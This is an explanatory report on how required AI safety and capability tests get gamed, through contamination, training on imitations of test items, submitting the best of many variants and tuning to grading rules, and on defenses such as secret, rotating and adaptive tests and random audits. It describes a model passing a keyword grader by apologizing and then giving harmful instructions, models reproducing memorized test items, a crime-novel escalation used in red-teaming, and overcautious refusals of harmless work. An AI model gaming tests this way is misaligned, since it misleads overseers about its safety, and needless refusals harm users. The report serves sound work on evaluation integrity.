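# Held-out, rotating and regulator-controlled AI tests as defenses against teaching to the test

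## How a required AI test becomes a training target

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A tester gives the model a set of questions, prompts or tasks (test items) and scores the answers by a fixed rule. Researchers call a reusable evaluation a benchmark. Some benchmarks measure skill at mathematics or programming. Others measure safety, such as whether a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon or whether a persistent user can talk it out of a refusal. A mandated evaluation is one that a law, standard or regulator requires. Once a developer needs a particular result, it has reason to teach to the test, which means preparing for the test in a way that raises the score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Regulators have four main defenses: keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly, inspecting at random, and using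 testers who change their approach as they go.

When a regulator tests whether a model refuses 500 particular prompts, it mainly wants to infer how the model will handle the millions of prompts that users will type after release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model which answers 60% of a standardized question set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from a set. The paper also argues that an evaluation can only establish a lower bound on ability. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A model passes a test for dangerous abilities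 by scoring low, so a pass can mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers failed to bring out what it can do.

Developers were chasing benchmark scores long before any law required them to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top a single benchmark. A legally required test adds a pass mark, and a developer who misses it could lose a market. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so permits anything whose measured score M reaches a threshold c. A developer who knows M and c in advance can aim at M and ignore G. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) treats this as a game in which the test designer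 moves first and the developer then chooses a response and spends resources on it. If making the model safer takes months and fitting it to the test takes a week, the rule gives the developer a reason to fit it to the test instead.

Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law is closer to the regulatory case than Goodhart's, which doesn't require bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant place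 Campbell's law among the adversarial failures, where the measured party has its own aims and knows which metric the regulator will use.

### Four routes to a misleading score

A test can become a training target by accident. Developers gather nearly all the text they can find, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes, and that text includes public test items. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can happen without anyone at the company noticing. An early hint came from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. Truong and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization. The sample is small, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

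*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The paper tested four public base models (models that have had only their first, broad training on text) by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one exercise from HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and then wrote out the next four in order, complete with the reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. None of this was in its input, so it must have been in the training data. An outsider who sees only the output cannot tell whether the problems were included by accident or on purpose, which makes it hard for a regulator to punish one and excuse the other.

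A developer can also train on the test items deliberately, or on close imitations of them. Suppose a regulator publishes 300 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions. The developer has another model write 50 variants of each, then trains its own model on all 15,000 until it refuses every one. Imitations are harder to detect than copies because a search for matching text will miss many of them. Rewording the test afterwards may not remove the advantage. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which exposure to test-specific information raised scores by 3 to 11 percentage points, and a gain remained when the tasks were reworded.

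A developer can raise its score without knowing the test items by testing many variants of a model and submitting the best one. Each score depends partly on chance, so picking the highest also favors the luckiest. A model whose true level is two standard errors below the pass mark (a standard error is the typical size of the chance component in a score) has roughly a 2% chance of passing in a single attempt. With twenty equally good variants, the chance that at least one passes is about 37% if their errors are independent. Variants of one model tested on the same items share much of their chance error, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each extra attempt. Something similar has happened on public leaderboards. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a finding that some providers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, could test multiple variants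 in ways that gamed the rankings on chatbot arenas, sites where users vote between the answers of competing models. Wohnig and colleagues add that exploiting unlimited submissions is often within current norms.

The remaining route is to tune a model to the test's known format or scoring rule. Safety tests are especially vulnerable because harm is hard to score, so testers rely on proxies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and criticizes the reliance on refusal rates and keyword matching, which measure actual harm only indirectly and invite gaming. If the grading program searches for refusal phrases, a model can pass by opening with an apology and then giving the harmful instructions.

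A test can become a training target even when its questions are new. DeepSWE is a set of 113 software tasks written from scratch to limit contamination, according to Epoch AI. Other researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the two versions and found that two recent models solved 13 and 16 percentage points fewer of the altered tasks than of the originals. The altered tasks may be harder, which could explain some of the drop, but the drop is also consistent with models having adapted to the way this particular test is written.

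### Improvement and inflation

It is reasonable for developers to prepare for a safety test. If testers find that a model gives dangerous advice to suicidal users and the developer retrains it, the score should go up, as the regulator intended. The improvement is legitimate if the model becomes safer everywhere, including in conversations no tester thought of. Score inflation is the part of a gain that does not carry over to other tests of the same thing.

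Most gains are probably a mixture of real improvement and score inflation. Say a model's rate of safe answers rises from 70% to 95% on the regulator's items, and from 70% to 80% on new items of the same kind and difficulty. Ten points of the gain are then improvement and fifteen are inflation. This estimate is accurate only if tuning to the regulator's test doesn't also raise scores on the new items. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, one of the traits that help pupils do well on two different tests. Similarly, a second safety test with the same format and grading as the first would make tuning to that format look like real improvement. The comparison has to vary the format too in order to detect this.

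*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives an example from anti-discrimination testing in which developers tune a classifier until it passes a check for equal rates of favorable decisions across groups, but it still discriminates through proxies for group membership. The test results are accurate, but the metric differs from what people care about, and keeping the test secret doesn't change that. Secrecy also doesn't broaden a narrow test. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as covering only risks that somebody had already defined, and found just two that tested for wholly unforeseen ones. A developer could score honestly on all 170 and still release a model that fails in a way nobody listed.

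### The four defenses

A held-out test set consists of items that the tester keeps from the developer, and out of training data, until the test runs and ideally afterwards. Keeping them only from the model is not enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a music exercise, gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, though the exercise specified none. Keeping items secret after the test is also difficult, because a tester usually reaches a commercial model over the internet and so sends every item to the provider. Truong and colleagues warn that the provider may log them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that companies promise not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. It also suggests planting canary data,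 distinctive markers that would later reveal that a model had trained on the test material.

Rotation is the planned replacement of test items with new ones. Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring a fixed fraction of the questions each round; researchers could study the retired questions, but nobody could use them for scoring again. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) went further and used an entirely new test, South Korea's university entrance exam, which the researchers gave to the models right after its public release. This rules out earlier exposure to those questions, but not practice on decades of similar exams.

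A randomized audit is an inspection whose target, time or content is chosen at random. A regulator might pick one of a company's released models in an unannounced week and run 200 items from a pool of 10,000. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system under test matches the one the public uses. Random timing helps with this because a developer who does not know the date has less opportunity to present a special version.

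In adaptive red-teaming, people or programs choose each attempt based on how the model answered the last one. If the model refuses a question about a poison, the tester might ask for a scene in a crime novel, then ask the model to correct the chemistry in that scene. The test has no fixed list of items for the developer to train on. Brundage and colleagues want standard procedures for most of an audit, but they regard loosely structured red-teaming as essential for finding failures that more orderly methods miss.

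The entries below follow from how each defense works, on the assumption that the regulator carries it out competently.

| Defense | Accidental leakage | Training on items or imitations | Submitting the best of many variants | Tuning to format or scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Blocks it while the items stay secret | Blocks copying; leaves open imitations based on the known design | Leaves it open unless the regulator caps submissions | Leaves it open if the format or rule is public |
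| Rotation | Blocks it for items newer than the training data | Blocks copying of retired items; leaves open imitations if new items resemble old ones | Partly blocks it: a lucky variant must pass again on new items | Leaves it open if only the items change |
| Randomized audit | Leaves it open if the pool of items is public | Partly blocks it: the developer must prepare for the whole pool | Partly blocks it: the released model faces another test | Leaves it open unless chance also decides the format |
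| Adaptive red-teaming | Mostly blocks it: testers compose attempts on the spot | Mostly blocks it; leaves open training on well-known attack patterns | Leaves it open if the developer may resubmit until it passes | Blocks tuning to a format; leaves open tuning to an automated judge |

None of the four defenses fully stops developers from submitting only their best variant. The direct remedy is an administrative rule that caps attempts or requires developers to report all of them. Changing only the questions also doesn't stop developers from tuning a model to the test's format, which is a reason to pair a secret or rotating set with some adaptive testing.

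### What the defenses cost

Keeping test questions secret makes the test less transparent, because outsiders who cannot read the questions cannot judge for themselves whether the test measures safety. Truong and colleagues would limit this loss by hiding the questions and answer keys while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Other researchers cannot check a score by repeating the test if its questions are secret, retired or improvised. A developer whose model fails is less able to examine, challenge and correct the result, since the evidence against the model may be the questions that the regulator has to protect. An authority in another country must either accept a result whose basis it cannot inspect or test the model again itself.

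## What theory predicts about hidden tests, repeated use and random audits

Even when the questions stay secret, every score a regulator reports reveals some information about the answer key. On a hidden test of 1,000 yes/no questions, a model that knows nothing about the subject would score about 50% by guessing. If the regulator returns an exact score after each attempt, the developer can raise that to about 60% in 100 attempts without seeing a question.

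### Leakage through scores

The developer starts by writing 100 programs, each of which converts the text of any question into a yes or a no by a different arbitrary but repeatable rule. It submits them one at a time. By chance, some score 52% and others 47%. When a program scores below half, the developer reverses all its answers, which turns 47% into 53%. The developer then combines the programs into a final one that answers each question with the majority answer of the 100, after any reversals.

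On a test with n questions, a random program's score has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the reversals, each program is above one half by 1/√(2πn) on average, which is 1.3 percentage points when n is 1,000. The programs guess independently of each other, so in a majority vote among k of them, this advantage grows faster than the noise. The expected accuracy of the vote is about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. With 1,000 questions, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%, for 100 submissions, 69% for 400 and 79% for 1,000. The majority vote would still score 50% on new questions, so the whole gain is score inflation.

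Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a slightly weaker version of this attack, which discards the submissions that score below half instead of reversing them. They prove that its gain is at least of the order √(k/n), and they tested it on a simulated contest modeled on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The simulation had 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The attacker scored well above chance on the leaderboard, but the final submission did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 answers. Kaggle rounds scores to five decimal places, which does not prevent the attack, because it works as long as the reported score is within about 1/√n of the exact one, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers.

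A regulator would probably notice a developer that submitted 100 coin-flipping models. The attack is harder to spot if the developer starts with two competent versions of a model that disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and uses an arbitrary rule to choose which version answers each question. Only the disputed questions then affect the score, so 100 replaces 1,000 in the formula. If each version is right on half of the disputed questions, 25 submissions raise the overall score by about 1.5 percentage points and 100 submissions by about 2.9. These gains are small, but they could be enough for a model to pass a test it would otherwise fail.

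Developers can also overfit a hidden test without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 hidden examples and 10,000 variables to predict a label from. None of the variables had any relation to the label. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. The analyst's only mistake was to use the hidden set both to choose variables and to score the classifier. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it keeps the model changes that raise its score on a regulator's hidden test and drops those that lower it.

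### Limiting what the scores reveal

The easiest remedy is to cap submissions. On a 1,000-question test, the random-guessing attack reaches about 52% with five submissions and 55% with 25. The formula depends only on the ratio of submissions to questions, so a regulator with four times as many questions can allow four times as many submissions for the same inflation.

A regulator can also tell developers less about their results. Dwork and colleagues use a counting argument to show why this helps. If all the feedback so far fits into b bits, a developer can have received at most 2^b different sequences of replies, so the chance that its next submission gets a misleading score is at most 2^b times what it would be without feedback. An exact score on 1,000 questions carries up to 10 bits, and a pass or fail carries one. The limit is even lower if the developer stops at its first pass, because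 it has seen only failures before each new attempt and so could have drawn up its whole list of submissions in advance. By a standard inequality, if m submissions each have a true score that is a fraction ε below the pass mark, the chance that at least one passes a test of n questions is at most m × exp(−2ε²n). For 20 attempts at 1,000 questions by models that are 5 percentage points too weak, the limit is 13%, and the actual chance is lower because the inequality covers the worst case. The protection weakens if the regulator tells the developer which questions or categories the model failed.

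Dwork and colleagues' own remedy, the reusable holdout, allows more feedback. It needs a practice set that the developer can use freely and a hidden set of the same kind. Applied to a mandated evaluation, it would work like this:

1. The developer reports a score on the practice set, say 88%.
2. The regulator privately runs the same model on the hidden set and compares the two scores. If they differ by less than a threshold, which the regulator blurs with a little random noise, it confirms the 88% and reveals nothing else.
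3. If they differ by more, the regulator reports the hidden score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, the regulator answers no more queries on that hidden set.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Here it limits how much any single test item can affect the reply, which makes it hard for the developer to fit the model to particular items.

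To keep m answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, the hidden set needs on the order of (ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))} items, where B is the budget for queries that reveal overfitting. The first factor, ln(m/β)/τ², is what the regulator would need if the developer chose all its queries in advance. The second accounts for the developer choosing queries in response to earlier answers. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, describes the limit on queries that reveal overfitting as quadratic in the size of the set.

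The constants in the proof are so large that 100 queries, with a budget of 10, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, require about 55 million hidden items. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with the reusable holdout, they used much less noise than the proof calls for, and 10,000 hidden examples were enough to prevent the false 63%. The answers could still be off by up to 4 points, because that was the threshold for confirming a practice score.

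This would be harder to run for AI models than for the simulated analyst. Developers would train on the practice set, so practice scores would usually be higher than hidden ones and each comparison would use up some of the budget.

*The Ladder* proposes a remedy that needs no practice set. The regulator keeps a record of each developer's best score and scores every new submission privately. If a new score beats the record by a set margin, the regulator rounds it to a multiple of that margin and publishes it. Otherwise the developer sees the old record again. An attacker who relies on random variation learns nothing from most attempts, because slightly lucky and unlucky submissions get the same reply. A margin of 5 percentage points also allows only about 20 updates between the worst possible score and the best, however many models the developer submits.

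The Ladder's error is the largest gap between the published record and the true quality of the best model so far. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test items, this error is at most of the order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). It therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of k, whereas the error can grow with the square root of k if the regulator publishes every score. They also prove that no rule can bring the error below the order √(log(k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the difference between these two bounds with a randomized version of the Ladder. Its error shrinks as n^(−0.4) rather than n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many test items instead of eight times.

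These guarantees are weak for a test of ordinary size. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the tightest bound on the error from Blum and Hardt's inequality is about 33 percentage points at 95% confidence. The Ladder did much better in their simulation with 4,000 answers, where a version that sets its margin automatically kept the attacker's score within the range expected from chance. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does honest entrants little harm, but it provides little evidence of how well the Ladder would stop dishonest ones.

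Submission caps and the Ladder both require the regulator to know who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs a test whose size grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. AI developers could get extra accounts through subsidiaries, or through customers who submit their own adapted versions of the same model. Competitors could also pool their results. Truong and colleagues discuss a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022) in which groups of agents infer a hidden scoring rule from each other's outcomes, and groups with different information end up with unequal chances to improve. For a regulator, this would mean that cooperating laboratories have as much information as a single developer who had made all of their attempts.

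All of these remedies rest on the assumption that information leaks only through the scores, so they don't protect against a provider that records the questions as they arrive.

### How many fresh questions are enough

New questions for each attempt would remove the leak, since a rule fitted to the old answers has no advantage on new questions. But new questions are expensive, so regulators may be tempted to use few of them, and scores on small tests vary more by chance. If a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n independently drawn questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The table shows this standard error for a model whose true rate is 90%.

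| Fresh items | Standard error (percentage points) | Range containing about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

On a 100-question test with a pass mark of 90%, a model whose true accuracy is 87% passes about 23% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 93% fails about 9% of the time. Quadrupling the number of questions only halves the sampling error in the score.

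Small test sets are even worse at detecting score inflation, because the regulator has to compare two noisy scores. When a model scores about 90% on both an old and a new test of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so a drop of up to about 8 points could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points, the regulator needs roughly 560 questions on each test.

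The standard error formula can mislead when safety tests look for rare failures, as they often do. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 100 attempts, its estimated standard error is zero, yet a model that fails 1% of the time would produce the same result in 37% of tests. At 95% confidence, zero failures in n attempts rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a model tends to refuse either all or none of 50 rewordings of one jailbreak, the rewordings count as closer to one attempt than to 50.

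A regulator that splits a fixed stock of questions into fresh batches avoids the inflation from reuse but gets noisier scores. If it splits 1,000 questions into 20 batches of 50, a model with a true rate of 90% gets a standard error of 4.2 points on each batch. For n questions split into k batches and a true rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)k/n). It grows with √(k/n), as does the worst-case inflation from reusing the full set k times. The noise from small batches affects honest developers too and is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, whereas reuse gives honest developers precise scores but lets dishonest ones inflate theirs.

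### Whether to announce what the test covers

The statistics describe what a developer could do with its scores. How much effort it puts into gaming the tests or into real safety depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Economists have modeled this choice for other kinds of inspection.

Edward Lazear (2006) studied an authority that can monitor only some of an agent's actions. According to Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), he found that when agents do not respond much to penalties, the authority can gain by announcing in advance what it will monitor. Suppose a regulator can test a model for only 20 of 100 hazards. Each hazard costs the developer 1 million dollars to fix, and the fine is 3 million for each tested hazard that the model still has. If the regulator names the 20 hazards, the developer fixes only those. If the regulator keeps the list secret, each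 hazard has a 20% chance of being on it, so the expected fine is 0.6 million per hazard and the developer fixes none. Secrecy works better once the fine exceeds 5 million, because the expected fine per hazard is then more than the cost of fixing it, and the developer fixes all 100.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about expected cost, knows the chance of a test, and fixes each hazard separately. The last assumption fits AI models poorly, because training a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request may make it refuse others. Announcing which hazards will be tested could therefore reduce other hazards too. The example also leaves out that an announcement makes it easier for the developer to train only for the exact wording of the test. Finally, some hazards are worse than others, so a regulator with weak penalties might do best to announce that it will always test for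 the worst ones and choose which others to test at random.

A regulator can instead publish every measure and conceal how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyzed this arrangement. As Truong and colleagues describe it, the designer tells the agent that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. They report that this can work better than the best fully transparent scheme if the agent dislikes risk and knows better than the designer which measures it can raise with little effort.

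The effect of random weights depends on the developer's attitude to risk. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between refusing harmful requests and giving honest answers. Each unit adds 1.2 points to the refusal measure or 1 point to the honesty measure. With published equal weights, the developer puts everything into refusals and scores 6, against 5.5 for an even split. Suppose the regulator instead flips a coin to decide whether refusals get 80% or 20% of the weight, with honesty getting the rest. Putting everything into refusals then scores either 9.6 or 2.4, which still averages 6, so a developer that cares only about the average doesn't change its behavior. The even split scores 5.8 or 5.2, which appeals to a developer that wants to avoid a very low score.

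AI developers probably know better than regulators which measures are easy to raise. Whether they avoid risk may depend on the pass mark. If the mark is 5 in this example, the even split always passes and the one-sided strategy passes half the time, so even a developer with no general dislike of risk would split its effort. If the mark is 7, the even split always fails, so the developer does better to gamble on refusals. Concealing the weights therefore works best when a balanced model can comfortably pass.

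The other theoretical work that Truong and colleagues review has mixed results. Braverman and Garg (2020) find that some randomness in scoring is necessary for the best balance between classifying people accurately and limiting the effort they put into changing their scores. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) find that secrecy can make classification less accurate when the designer doesn't know what the people being classified believe about the hidden rule. For instance, a developer who wrongly thinks that a secret test penalizes every mention of toxic chemicals might train a model to refuse to help with a student's chemistry homework.

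### When secrecy makes developers too cautious

Leitner and Williams examine that kind of overreaction in banking, where the Federal Reserve has kept much of its stress-test method secret. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows the risky asset's value in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate of it. The safe asset always passes the test. The risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise the bank must give it up and pay a cost c. The bank always prefers to hold the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset's value in a crisis is high enough.

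If the regulator reveals its estimate before the bank invests, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is above the threshold, even if it knows that the estimate is too high. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank invests only if p × u is at least (1 − p) × c, where p is its chance of passing, u is its profit from the asset and c is its cost of failing. With a profit of 10 million, the bank needs to be at least 75% sure of passing if failure costs 30 million, and at least 90% sure if failure costs 90 million. Some of the investments it avoids because of this risk would have been good for society.

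Leitner and Williams show that secrecy is still better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the threshold freely, because it can make the test easier until the excessive caution disappears. Transparency can be better if the threshold is fixed, or if the regulator has to apply the same threshold to very different banks. Partial disclosure is sometimes better than either, for example when the regulator tells the bank that its estimate is very high but otherwise stays silent. The published version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), finds that this kind of partial disclosure may be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortages do little harm.

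For an AI developer, the safe asset would correspond to a model that refuses anything questionable, and the risky asset might correspond to a feature that gives detailed advice about medication. Under a secret test with a severe penalty, the developer may remove the feature even if it helps patients. This part of the analogy seems plausible. A law that sets one pass mark for every developer would match the case in which transparency can be better than secrecy. A regulator could reduce the problem by also testing for needless refusals.

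The analogy is weaker in two places. First, the bank knows the true value of its asset, but developers are often unsure what their own models can do, as the jump from 5% to 71% in the Naptime experiment illustrates. When they are unsure, secrecy has less private knowledge to bring out. Second, the bank in the model games the test by buying assets that the regulator overvalues, but it cannot change the regulator's estimate. An AI developer who knows the questions can raise its score by training on them, which makes disclosure more damaging than in the banking model.

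Leitner and Williams also warn that if a regulator shows how its method treats some hypothetical loan portfolios, banks may crowd into those portfolios because they know how the test will treat them. Sample questions could have a similar effect on AI developers, who might all make their models safe in the same few situations.

### How often to audit

Random audits rely on the threat of a penalty. Say that a developer gains g by tuning its model to the test instead of making it safer. The regulator audits a given model with probability q, an audit detects the tuning with probability d, and detection leads to a penalty F. The developer's expected profit from cheating is g − qdF, so cheating does not pay if

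q × d × F ≥ g.

In a hypothetical case, tuning to the test saves the developer 20 million dollars, the penalty is 150 million dollars, and an audit has a 60% chance of detecting the tuning. The regulator must then audit with a probability of at least 20/(0.6 × 150), or about 22%, to deter tuning. This assumes that the developer weighs only expected profit, knows the odds, and keeps the gain even if it pays the penalty. Field trials of audits in other industries test whether firms respond this way.

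A cap on the penalty can make deterrence impossible. At 60% detection, a maximum fine of 30 million gives an expected penalty of only 18 million even when the regulator audits every model, which is less than the 20 million gain. No fine below about 33 million can work. A developer's assets also limit the penalty, since it cannot pay more than it owns. A fixed maximum works worst against the developers with the most to gain. With a penalty of 150 million, the required audit probability rises from 22% to 44% if the gain doubles to 40 million, and no audit rate is high enough once the gain exceeds 90 million.

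Poor detection has the same effect. If audits catch only 10% of cheating, even auditing every model produces an expected penalty of only 15 million, and the developer still comes out ahead. The regulator then needs a higher penalty or better audits. Using more questions improves an audit by reducing the standard error of the score. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives safe answers 95% of the time, when the true rate on new questions is 90%. An auditor who uses 100 new questions and accuses any developer whose model scores 91% or lower will catch this one about 68% of the time. With 400 questions and a cutoff of 93%, the auditor will catch it about 98% of the time. Detection also falls if the developer can recognize the auditor's account and give it a more careful model.

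The auditor will sometimes accuse an honest developer. In the 100-question audit, a model that truly gives safe answers 95% of the time falls at or below the cutoff in about 6% of cases. Honest developers therefore also face an expected penalty, and the condition becomes q × (d − a) × F ≥ g, where a is the rate of false accusations. The required audit probability is then 21.5% with 100 questions and about 14% with 400 questions, where the rate of false accusations is about 5%.

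Leitner and Williams find that a regulator free to set any penalty could get close to the ideal outcome by choosing an enormous one and failing almost nobody. The audit condition similarly allows a tiny q if F is large enough. In practice, laws limit penalties, and a huge penalty would give honest developers who might be falsely accused a strong reason to make their models refuse too much. One alternative is to tie the penalty to the gain, for instance by taking the model off the market until it passes a new test, so that developers who earn more from the model would also lose more.

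## How AI models score on public, unseen and adaptive tests

To find out how inflated a score is, researchers write a new version of a public test and give both versions to the same models. A model that does worse on the new version may have memorized the old questions. But the new questions may also be harder, or the developer may have picked this model from many variants because it happened to do well on the old test. A regulator has reason to keep questions secret if the cause is memorization, limit submissions if it is selection, and change the pass mark if the new questions are harder.

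### New versions of old tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two tests that image-recognition researchers had used for almost ten years. Models have to name what is shown in tiny pictures (CIFAR-10) or larger photographs (ImageNet). The researchers assembled 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labeling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

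Harder images seem to explain this drop better than a decade of tuning to the same test images. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older kind of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Part of that difference is an effect of the scale, because percentages near 100% compress differences in ability. Converting the scores to positions on a normal curve corrects for this, and both models then fall by about 0.45 standard deviations, as one would expect if the new images were harder for every model. Recht and colleagues also attribute the drop to harder images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the researchers could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images they had collected.

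A regulator that rotates its questions could misread a drop like this. If the pass mark were 80%, the best ImageNet model in the study would have passed the original test with 82.9% and failed the new one with 72.2%. The model had not changed, and there is little sign that anyone had gamed the original test.

Kaggle contests avoid differences in difficulty between tests, because the organizers split one pool of hidden data into a set for the public leaderboard and a set for the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs and other researchers compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public scores were a remarkably good guide to the final order, even though thousands of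 teams may compete in one contest.

The attacks that work in theory seem to have been rare in practice. One likely reason is that Kaggle's entrants had little to gain from them, since the final ranking used data they could not probe. A regulator could copy this by giving developers feedback on one hidden set and using another to decide whether they pass. If it used a single set for both, the Kaggle results would be much weaker evidence of what developers would do.

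Language models can also overfit in a way that Kaggle's entrants could not, because the test itself may be in their training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. The problem writers each saw three GSM8k examples and used no AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

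The researchers checked the difficulty much more closely than most such studies can:

- They showed people four GSM8k problems and one new one, and asked for the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People working against the clock solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones.
- Two older language models, which had trained on data from before GSM8k existed, did about equally well on both sets.

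The most affected models still lost 8 percentage points on the new problems. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that scores 85% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of only about one point. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k text also tended to lose more, which suggests that some of it was in their training data. This relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation in the losses, so memorizing exact text is probably not the whole explanation. Most of the ability was real even in models that had overfitted. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

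The leading models of 2024, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, scored about as well on the new arithmetic problems as on the old ones. Their training data may still have included the old problems. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models were good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that it would be odd for a company to clean the data of its largest model alone. If they are right, a test that a model has nearly mastered can't be used to tell whether the model has trained on it. By contrast, two recent models did noticeably worse on the harder DeepSWE programming tasks when researchers altered them.

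Correcting mistakes in a test's answer key can also change the results. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes GSM8k-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Strong models make so few real mistakes on an easy test that a handful of wrong answers in the key can hide the difference between them. When a regulator keeps its test secret, fewer outsiders can point out such mistakes.

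### Putting the test into the training data

When a model's scores differ between two versions of a test, there is some doubt about the cause, because outsiders rarely know what the model trained on. Researchers can remove that doubt by deliberately training models on the test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), using MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. They trained dozens of small models from scratch, each on web text mixed with anywhere from zero to 3,162 copies of the test. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

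Up to ten copies barely affected the scores, but around 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%. This was no better than the scores of models that had never seen the test, so the entire gain in this experiment was score inflation.

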